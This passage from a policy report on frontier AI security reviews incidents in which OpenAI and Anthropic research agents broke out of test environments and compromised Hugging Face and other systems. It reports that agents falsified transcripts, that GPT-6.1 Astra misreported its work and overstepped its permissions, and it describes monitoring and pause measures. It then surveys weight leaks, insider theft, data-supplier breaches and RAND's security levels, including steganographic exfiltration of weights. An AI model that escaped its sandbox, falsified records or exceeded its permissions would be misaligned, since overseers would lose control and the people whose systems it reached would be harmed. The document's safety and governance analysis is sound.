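GPT-5.6 Sol is the most awkward case for a rule about unreleased models. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that customers get. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe. But if it holds, the same weights can be fairly safe in a product and dangerous in a laboratory. The risk may then come from a kind of research use, in which a capable model has tools, few safeguards, a lot of time and instructions to attack something.

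A rule limited to unreleased models would have covered the prototype but not GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule that took effect when a company prepared to release a model would have missed the prototype because, according to the August report, OpenAI never intended to release it. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, had called it a "pre-release model". Company policies can leave a similar gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company assesses and reduces serious risks, applies to externally deployed models but only "in some cases" to internal ones.

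Whether a model has been released still matters. Most of the activity came from the prototype, while one GPT-5.6 agent reproduced an existing attack and another used a credential from the message board. OpenAI later found that attempts to cheat and to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that training had rewarded some of these attempts. Only a few staff had used the model, so they had little chance to notice such behavior in ordinary work. The May warnings and the September incident both occurred during training, before any release was possible.

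It makes sense to base duties on how a developer uses a model, and to require extra caution with a new model because less is known about it. A rule on research use would also cover security firms and universities that test public models without safeguards, so it would need to apply only to models above a minimum level of capability, as would a rule on access to tools.

### Controls on test environments

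Anthropic accepts that testing a model without its usual safeguards is safe only if the test environment keeps the model contained. The environment has to replace the protection that filters provide in a product.

In its statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI argues that frontier training should take place without live internet access. The company now runs workloads in virtual machines, cuts whole clusters off from the internet and has its strongest models look for ways to escape. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing services shared by many sandboxes, because these need as much protection as the sandboxes themselves.

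A well-designed network doesn't help if someone sets it up wrongly, as happened in the Irregular tests. Anthropic concluded that carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. Testers could try to connect to an outside address from each machine the model will be able to reach, and start only if every attempt fails. They should also remove tasks that cannot be solved and check the instructions, since Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag. OpenAI is training its models to report a broken task or stop.

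Limiting an agent's credentials reduces what it can do if it escapes. Many of OpenAI's test workloads had shared one credential, which let agents in separate tests write to the same place. Removing it from new workloads on 5 and 6 July was not enough by itself, because agents had a new message board by 8 July. OpenAI also could not control the credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online.

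OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the wider system the company introduced afterwards. The system covers all evaluations and reinforcement learning in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covers.

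OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its monitoring, and the next incident may look different. Monitoring also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs used by its monitors, though the two findings may concern different records.

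Someone then has to stop the run, which OpenAI's staff had the chance to do on 27 June. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out a new rule that staff should pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so an hour could pass before anyone intervenes. The new rule would probably have limited the Hugging Face attack, which took many hours to spread, but it might have been too slow for Mythos 5's software package, which was online for only about an hour. According to IT之家, OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Deciding to stop a model now takes longer than stopping it, and OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be automatic in severe cases.

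Outside testing companies need to follow the same rules. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines had internet access, and Anthropic acknowledges that both could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. A contract could specify who checks the connection, who watches the logs, who may stop a test and who informs anyone the test harms. Anthropic says it will check its vendors more rigorously, but it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is sensible, because the developer decides whether to hand over a model without its usual safeguards.

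Victims need prompt notice so that they can replace stolen credentials and look for further damage. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection. Anthropic identified its incidents on 24 July and notified the three organisations on 27 July, but had not reached one of them by the time it published its account. The other two had noticed nothing, although the earliest incidents dated from April. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicts that the case will raise questions about liability and disclosure standards.

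METR also wants independent researchers to investigate the causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that they would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

### Pauses and safety cases

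OpenAI locked down the prototype's weights by 23 July and stopped all training and use of the model by 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review began. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, also records that Anthropic temporarily halted training.

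These measures did not prevent OpenAI's September incident. The company responded by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. The pauses were voluntary, and OpenAI decided when to resume.

OpenAI separately shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She also said it was more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Testing caught these problems before release, but a model that exceeds its permissions can also cause trouble while staff use it internally, so cancelling its release removes only part of the risk. OpenAI now requires an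 alignment evaluation of Astra models before wider internal use.

In late September OpenAI also proposed that frontier training runs should require a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), written mainly with internal deployment in mind, applies it to decisions about developing a model as well as deploying one.

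A safety case for a training run might start with the claim that the model cannot seriously harm anyone outside the training environment. The developer would break this into narrower claims, such as that the model cannot reach the internet and that monitors would detect an attempt, and give evidence for each. An event like the September incident would disprove the claim that the model cannot reach the internet, and the developer would have to either stop the run or show that the rest of the argument still held.

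Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the initial evidence has to come from earlier models and smaller runs. OpenAI was gathering such evidence in August while it held back its largest run. The case based on this evidence also needs regular review, because behaviour can change during training, as it did in a run that contributed to the July prototype. thezvi doubts that OpenAI's proposal would be enough, but considers it far better than current practice if the company fully carries it out.

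By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases for its own models. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. On 16 November the company also signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research lab Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

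- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer's intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The model has not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will see selected unreleased models, checkpoints and training data. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after it signed the agreements, too soon for the new assessments to have much influence on the release.

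## What has leaked so far, and by which routes

Publicly documented leaks of AI assets have often begun when someone who had received a copy passed it on, an employee took files, or criminals attacked a company that held the material for others. Few began with a break-in at a leading developer.

### Early recipients

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a torrent on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating, and hobbyists were soon running the smallest model on laptops. In June two American senators wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risk of misuse. In July Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

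Nobody has publicly identified the person who posted LLaMA. Meta did not report a break-in, so the most likely source is an approved researcher or someone who got the files from one.

The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. An anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that Mistral sold only through an interface. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model built on Llama 2. Mistral did not name the customer or demand the model's removal, and Mensch suggested only that the uploader might credit the company.

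A watermark can help a developer find out whose copy leaked, but only afterwards. Once Meta and Mistral had sent the files out, they depended on every recipient to keep them private.

### Insiders

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. On 21 May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account, and he continued for about a year. According to his first indictment, he pasted the contents of Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. In December 2023, shortly before leaving, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

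The files described the systems Google uses to train its models. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) lists designs for Google's own AI chips, software that coordinates thousands of chips, and details of a custom networking card. The case did not concern model weights. Reports differ on how much was taken because the charges grew. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that prosecutors first alleged the theft of more than 500 files, later alleged more than 1,000, and presented evidence at trial on more than 2,000 pages.

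While still at Google, Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he had an intern use his identification card so that he would seem to be in the office while he was in China promoting the company. After learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive, Google found the uploads in late December 2023, 19 months after the first one.

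In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. He found too little evidence that Ding, while taking the files, knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison, but the standard range for Ding's sentence was zero to six months. On 1 September the judge exceeded that range and sentenced him to 12 months less a day, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution.

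In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to Ding, a former Google engineer (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). He is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In a promotional document, Zhisuan claimed that it needed only to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform and adapt it to China. The document does not prove that anyone built such a platform from the stolen files.

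### Contractors that produce training data

A supplier may hold confidential material from several competing developers. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, had kept project documents for Meta, Google and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open. Scale then disabled public sharing. The exposure was accidental, and it is unclear whether any competitor read the documents.

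A more serious breach in 2026 affected Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors, engineers and other professionals to produce training data for Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Clubic's *Les secrets les mieux gardés de l’IA menacés après une fuite* traces the attack to a criminal group called TeamPCP. The group first compromised Trivy, a security scanner, and through it stole the credentials a developer used to publish LiteLLM, a popular tool for connecting applications to AI services. On 27 March it released two malicious versions of LiteLLM. They were online for about 40 minutes, long enough to compromise Mercor.

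The extortion group Lapsus$ then offered to sell what it said were 939 gigabytes of Mercor's source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of recorded interviews. Mercor confirmed a breach but not the authenticity or size of the data on offer, according to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*. The stolen data appears to include contractors' identity documents, faces and voices. The attackers may also have reached clients' datasets and information about secret projects, but Mercor did not comment on that.

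Clubic reports that the developers worried less about personal data than about their labelling instructions, data selection criteria and training strategies. A competitor could apply these methods to its own data without the stolen datasets. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but continued working with the company. Contractors filed five lawsuits, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*.

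Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports that Mercor lost Meta's business because of the breach, but by July was negotiating a valuation of $20 billion, twice its earlier one. Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, reports that the founders of two competitors have since criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. The critics have a commercial interest in the dispute, and Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone to copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

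In May, LiteLLM's developers accidentally published a master key. They removed the file containing it but did not cancel the key, and in October an attacker used it to distribute another malicious version of LiteLLM, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. People downloaded that version about 49,000 times in roughly two hours.

### Companies that host and run models

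Researchers had demonstrated the danger of shared hosting two years earlier. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how a team from Wiz, a cloud security company, uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. The team escaped the software containers that separated customers and could then reach other customers' private models, datasets and code. All three companies fixed the flaws. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face by other routes and, as Hugging Face disclosed, reached some of its internal datasets.

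The October 2026 breaches at Fireworks AI had wider effects. Fireworks runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, some of whom also use it to train their own. On 6 October it discovered that an intruder had used internal credentials to read environment variables, which are settings that often hold passwords and keys. In its first notice, the company said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or training data.

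Fireworks revised this account on 9 November. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes the new wording, in which Fireworks reported "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. An incomplete model is probably a checkpoint from an unfinished training run. "Impact" could mean that the intruder copied the models, altered them or only had access to them. Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks listed model weights among the compromised data, but does not identify their owners.

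The same notice disclosed a second breach. On 23 October criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day they used that access to reach the machines and run their own program on them. They obtained datasets, billing records and internal data, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). A Bloomberg story, published by Claims Journal as *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), cites an unnamed person who put the loss at tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Investigators linked the first breach to a financially motivated criminal group, but Fireworks has not said who was behind the second.

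Fireworks' customers learned about their losses gradually. Notion, which makes note and document software, used Fireworks to classify what people asked its AI assistant. Fireworks warned it on 2 November, nine days after the intruder had reached the research machines. At first the breach seemed to involve only synthetic test data, but by 8 November it was clear that the attackers had transcripts of real conversations, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* (2026). Fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were involved. The transcripts did not include users' names but contained everything they had typed, including any passwords. Inc. Russia reports that the breach also exposed the names, addresses, birth dates and driving licence numbers of nearly 150,000 Uber drivers.

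Cursor, an AI code editor, had given Fireworks a key to a storage area. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026) sets out what the attacker did with it:

1. The attacker copied records of users' coding sessions, mostly from 2025, some of which contained working credentials.
2. Those credentials opened several of Cursor's internal tools, including archives of source code.
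3. On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to put a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace.

The extension was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users received it. It tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to their computers, but programming errors prevented this on many of them, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*. The coding sessions came from users who had not switched on Cursor's privacy mode, so Cursor could have used the sessions as training data. Removing credentials from the records before sharing them would have blocked the attacker's second step.

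The attackers may have been looking for access to AI services rather than datasets or models. Wiz counted at least 14 AI development platforms that reported security incidents between October and early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). In several cases the attackers wanted keys to AI services, which let them run models at the victim's expense or resell the access. Wiz could not attribute all the attacks to one group. Fireworks believes its attackers also wanted this kind of access. If so, they probably took the datasets only because they came across them.

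### Why distillation is a different route

A company distills a rival's model through customer accounts. It needs its own base model and computing power, and the resulting imitation may be better at some tasks than others. Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, so the rival has to spot suspicious accounts among its paying customers and limit what they can extract.

In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI warned that six AI companies based in China had run large-scale distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

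Senior American officials had already called the practice "stealing" in July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong model called Kimi K3. But Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* points out that nobody outside the company knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own work. This makes the value of a distillation campaign hard to measure, unlike that of a stolen weights file, which would be a complete copy of the model.

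Distillation can work better if the copier has a model's reasoning as well as its answers, because the reasoning shows how to reach those answers. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that researchers at Xint found a flaw in compaction, OpenAI's method of condensing long conversations. The flaw let them move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. Their demonstration is not evidence that a competitor used the flaw.

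Someone copying a model could also use stolen accounts to make their questions seem to come from many unrelated customers. On 16 October attackers broke into OpenCode, a coding tool that stores users' keys to AI services. OpenCode called this a large-scale distillation attack, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). Users received unexpected bills of hundreds of dollars or more. Criminals reselling access could equally have run up these bills, so they do not confirm OpenCode's explanation.

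### Whether anyone has stolen a leading model

Two authoritative statements about leaked weights seem to conflict. RAND wrote in 2024 that one or two leading models had already leaked irreversibly. The International AI Safety Report, compiled by experts from many countries, stated in February 2026 that no confirmed theft of weights was known as of December 2025.

Both can be correct, because a leak need not be a theft. LLaMA and the Mistral model fit RAND's description, since nobody can recall the copies. But Meta and Mistral had given the files to outsiders, and as far as anyone knows nobody broke in to get them. RAND may have written "one or two" because it is debatable whether an old, compressed Mistral model is a leading one. Ding did commit theft, but he did not steal weights.

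Later reports weaken the statement in the International AI Safety Report. Google's threat intelligence group said on 8 September 2026 that extortionists had stolen proprietary AI data, including models, source code and research, in the second quarter of the year. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) reports that the victims were in technology, healthcare, pharmaceuticals and media but does not name them, so outsiders cannot check which models the thieves took or whether they got complete weights. Fireworks is a named victim, but its wording does not make clear whether anyone copied the unfinished models.

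| Case | Asset | How the person or group got it | Theft of weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Complete weights | Probably through an approved researcher | No, unauthorised disclosure |
| Mistral, 2024 | Compressed weights of an older model | Through a customer's employee | No, unauthorised disclosure |
| Ding, 2022–2023 | Chip designs and software for training systems | As a Google employee | No, theft of methods |
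| Mercor, 2026 | Contractors' data; possibly clients' datasets and project details | Through malicious software | None reported |
| Fireworks, 2026 | Customers' datasets and incomplete models | With internal credentials and through a cloud provider | Possible, but only of customers' models |
| Google's unnamed extortion victims, 2026 | Models, code and research | Not public | Probably, on Google's account |
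| Distillation campaigns | Answers from public models | Through customer accounts | No |

If Google's account is right, criminals have probably stolen the weights of some company's models. But none of these cases is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's finished weights.

### Limits of the public record

The absence of a confirmed theft of a frontier model is weak evidence that none has happened. A leak is public immediately when someone posts the model on 4chan or Hugging Face, but a government that steals the same model will probably keep quiet, and the developer may never notice. Google took 19 months to discover what Ding had done on its own network, and he was an employee with ordinary access, not a state attacker at the top of RAND's scale.

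Some victims know about a theft but do not announce it. Data protection rules may partly explain which thefts become public. Uber sent notices to several state attorneys general because it had lost drivers' personal details. A company that loses a checkpoint or a training method may have no loss of personal data to report, so breaches at data suppliers are probably overrepresented in the public record.

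Disclosure can also take months. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that data from the March attack on LiteLLM's users appeared online in August. The October attacks may take longer to investigate because investigators were overwhelmed. The security company Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Steven Adair, president of the security firm Volexity, said in Mint's *AI hacks are coming thick and fast and overwhelming the internet* that he expected a "massive number" of disclosures in the following weeks and months.

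The record contains exaggeration as well as gaps. Extortionists want their haul to look valuable, as Lapsus$ did when it advertised Mercor's data. Victims often give a narrow account at first and widen it later. The confirmed cases give only a minimum for how often AI assets leak, and they are a poor guide to which route thieves use most.

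## Protecting weights and unpublished methods from theft

Many of the leaks described so far began with someone who already had access. A developer also has to plan for outsiders, from amateurs to intelligence services, and stopping an intelligence service takes stronger protection than stopping an amateur. A 2024 RAND study sets out a scale that matches protection for weights to the attacker a developer wants to stop.

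### RAND's scale for weights

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money they can spend on one operation. It then collected 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- misusing existing passwords and keys
- undermining the system that controls access
- going around that system
- attacks specific to AI
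- unusual routes into networks or data, such as eavesdropping
- physical break-ins
- attacks through suppliers
- recruiting, bribing or blackmailing people.

Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, because a thief needs only one complete route to the weights.

Each of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describes a system that should stop attackers in the class with the same number. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 also meets SL1 and SL2.

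| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Encryption, access logs, multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals trying their luck | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, hardware login keys, tracking of copies, outside penetration tests |
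| SL3 | OC3: criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | A few central copies, interfaces that resist copying, two-person approval, staff screening |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
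| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

The biggest practical change comes at SL3. SL2 mostly applies ordinary good practice everywhere, and it leaves out insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. From SL3 upwards, a developer has to assume that some defences will fail, so RAND asks for independent layers, each of which should hold even if an attacker has defeated all the others. It recommends two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The security team also grows, from at least two dozen people at SL3 to about 100 at SL4.

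These levels rest heavily on expert judgement. RAND's 32 interviewees included eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. On a scale from 1 to 5, experts rated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker against an ordinary technology company with basic protection. RAND generally placed each defence at the lowest level where the attack it stops seemed feasible. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the scores as a rough centre of opinion rather than true averages.

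The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The lower levels are therefore close to established practice, and the upper two are informed estimates that nobody has publicly tested. RAND warns that it may have underestimated attackers, because many of the national security experts it spoke to said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

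AI may also have made the scale outdated. RAND measures attackers partly by how many people they have and how many months they work, but OpenAI's agents took less than a day to gain administrator access at Hugging Face. A small criminal group with similar agents might do work that RAND expected to require a much larger team. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the 2024 definitions of attackers unchanged. A developer that meets SL3 as RAND wrote it may therefore be less secure than RAND intended.

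### How long it takes to copy a model

Because the weights are so large, a developer can slow a thief down by limiting how much data may leave the systems that hold them. The time a thief needs to copy the file over the network is then:

time to copy = size of the weights / permitted outflow

A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, stored at 4 bits each takes up 1.4 terabytes. If the developer allows 10 gigabytes of data out per day, a thief who can use the whole allowance needs 140 days to copy the model, so the security team has that long to notice the theft.

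A thief who can compress the file by a factor of k needs only 140/k days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could shrink weights 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, which would cut some thefts from months to days, although its main tests used small models. Those factors are relative to weights stored at 16 bits each. A model stored at 4 bits is already a quarter of that size, so it could be shrunk only 4 to 25 times further, which would cut the 140 days to between about 6 and 35.

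RAND anticipated part of this problem. It advised developers to assume the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than the file, because thieves may find ways to compress it and part of a model may be dangerous on its own. If the upper end of the new estimate holds for frontier models, a tenfold margin is too small.

A developer can respond by lowering the limit, but it must stay high enough to let customers' answers out. Suppose a service sends each of 10 million customers about 5,000 words a day, or 30 kilobytes of text. The limit must then be at least 300 gigabytes a day, enough to carry out the whole 1.4-terabyte model in less than five days. A limit of 10 gigabytes a day would leave room for only about 330,000 customers. Images, sound and video would push the minimum much higher.

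An attacker who controls the server can use steganography (hiding a message inside innocent material) to conceal pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, then collect them through customer accounts. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that companies running models often have to let hundreds of gigabytes in and out of their data centres every day.

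The conflict can be severe. RAND's suggested limit for SL4 would cap everything that leaves the protected systems at, for example, 5% of the size of the weights per year. For the model above, that is 70 gigabytes a year, or about 190 megabytes a day, enough for about 6,400 of those customers. RAND's experts disagreed about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought they would do little to prevent theft and would greatly harm legitimate use.

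The conflict is much milder before release, when there are no customers. Five thousand employees reading the same amount of text would need 150 megabytes a day, which is within the SL4 limit. Agents that write code all day could reach that limit quickly, and a developer that trains in several data centres has to move weights between them. Even so, a strict limit is more practical for an unreleased model than for a popular product.

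### Defences around the weights

Limiting network traffic does not stop a thief from walking out with a drive, and it does not protect a forgotten copy on a less secure server. The other defences restrict who can access the weights and what those people can do with them.

A developer can start by reducing the number of copies of the weights. Researchers like to copy a model to another machine for an experiment, and every copy needs the same protection as the original. At SL2, the developer either prevents unapproved copies or regularly searches its network for them. At SL3, staff can't make their own copies, and the weights stay in a few central places, such as one each for training, research and public use. Another full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, and RAND would limit the ability to make one to 20 people. Limiting copies is hardest during training,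 which keeps producing new checkpoints.

For staff who work with the weights, RAND offers three ways to make copying difficult:

- Staff use only functions that the security team has reviewed. They can send in text and get text back. Researchers who are adjusting the model can send in training signals and receive a limited set of results.
- Researchers run their own code in a secure environment that lets out very little data, such as 400 kilobytes an hour.
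- Researchers work freely with the weights on computers that have no outside connection, in a room where nobody can bring in or take out storage devices.

A function needs careful review even if it never copies the whole weight file, because a user can collect all the weights from a function that returns one at a time. Many existing tools, including popular software for debugging and for studying how models work internally, fail RAND's test because they need full access to the weights. Safety researchers who rely on those tools would have to work in the isolated room or wait for someone to build replacements.

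RAND also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte of output a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. One person could take out 12 gigabytes a year, or about 1% of a 1-terabyte model. All 50 accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, which may be enough for a compressed copy of the model. The quota therefore works well against a single disgruntled employee but much less so against a hacker who has taken over many accounts.

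The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have any access. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others thought that limit was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND settled on a maximum of 50 people for the isolated computers.

At SL3, at least two people must approve each change to sensitive code, and the software must not contain an emergency override that lets one person skip the check. This prevents a lone insider, or a hacker who has taken over one employee's laptop, from weakening these controls. A hacker with two laptops could still propose and approve a change overnight, before other staff notice. SL4 therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours, during which other staff can see the change and block it. Neither measure helps much if colleagues approve each other's requests without reading them.

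#### Confidential computing and hardware custody

Encryption protects a stored file, but a chip has to decrypt the weights in order to use them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in a protected part of the hardware that other programs, and even the operator of the data centre, should not be able to read. In RAND's version it works as follows:

1. The protected hardware generates an encryption key and never lets it out.
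2. The developer stores the weights in a form that only this key can decrypt.
3. The hardware checks that the program asking to run is one that the developer has audited and signed.
4. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area, runs the model and releases only its answer.

This describes a finished model answering questions. A training program would also have to save the altered weights in encrypted form.

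RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for routine use on AI chips. It is now available on recent Nvidia chips, but *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes gaps in the protection. The chips control access to their main memory but do not encrypt it, so someone who can physically probe the hardware might still read the weights. The protection also fails unless every machine that shares the work supports confidential computing. Confidential computing adds roughly 10 to 20% to response times, and most AI services still run without it.

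Jain and colleagues propose an additional defence that scatters the weights around the chip's memory, so that a thief who captures the raw contents struggles to reassemble them. It needs no new hardware and barely slows the model, but it fails against an attacker who controls the server's operating system. They are mainly concerned with finished models on rented machines. They think training is less exposed because it usually runs on clusters that the developer controls more closely.

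SL4 attackers may know of software flaws that nobody else has found, so RAND wants hardware to enforce the most important limits. A cable with a low maximum speed keeps outgoing data below the limit even if an intruder controls every computer on the network. Simple chips at the boundary can accept requests to run the model and block everything else. A one-way connection can carry security logs to a separate machine where an intruder cannot edit them.

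For SL5, RAND recommends going further and developing a device similar to a hardware security module, the sealed unit that banks use to hold encryption keys. The weights would stay inside, and the device would only answer requests. It still has to be designed and built. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked a tamper-proof module for weights eighth in importance for AI security, and wider use of confidential computing fourth.

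#### Checking answers for hidden data

Customers' traffic remains a possible route for theft however well the developer guards everything else. Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to protect this route, based on how language models choose words. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software uses a random number to pick one. Anyone with the same model and random number can repeat the calculation and see which token the software should have picked.

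A separate server can therefore check the answers before or after they reach customers. If an attacker has changed some words to encode pieces of the weights, the answers will no longer match the calculation. Unaltered answers sometimes differ from it too, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so an attacker can still hide a little data among these differences.

Rinberg and colleagues measured how much data a thief could hide in the output of open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, hidden data could make up less than 0.5% of the information sent out, which would slow a thief by a factor of more than 200. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of one. The checking server can also process a finished answer several times faster than the original server wrote it, so checking requires only modest extra computing.

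The estimate assumes that the checking server is out of the attacker's reach, on separate hardware with separate software, and that the thief can get the weights out only through the model's answers. The method can't catch a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour, because the repeated calculation would give the same result. The paper gives the rate of false alarms as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, which would be an important difference for a company sending out millions of answers.

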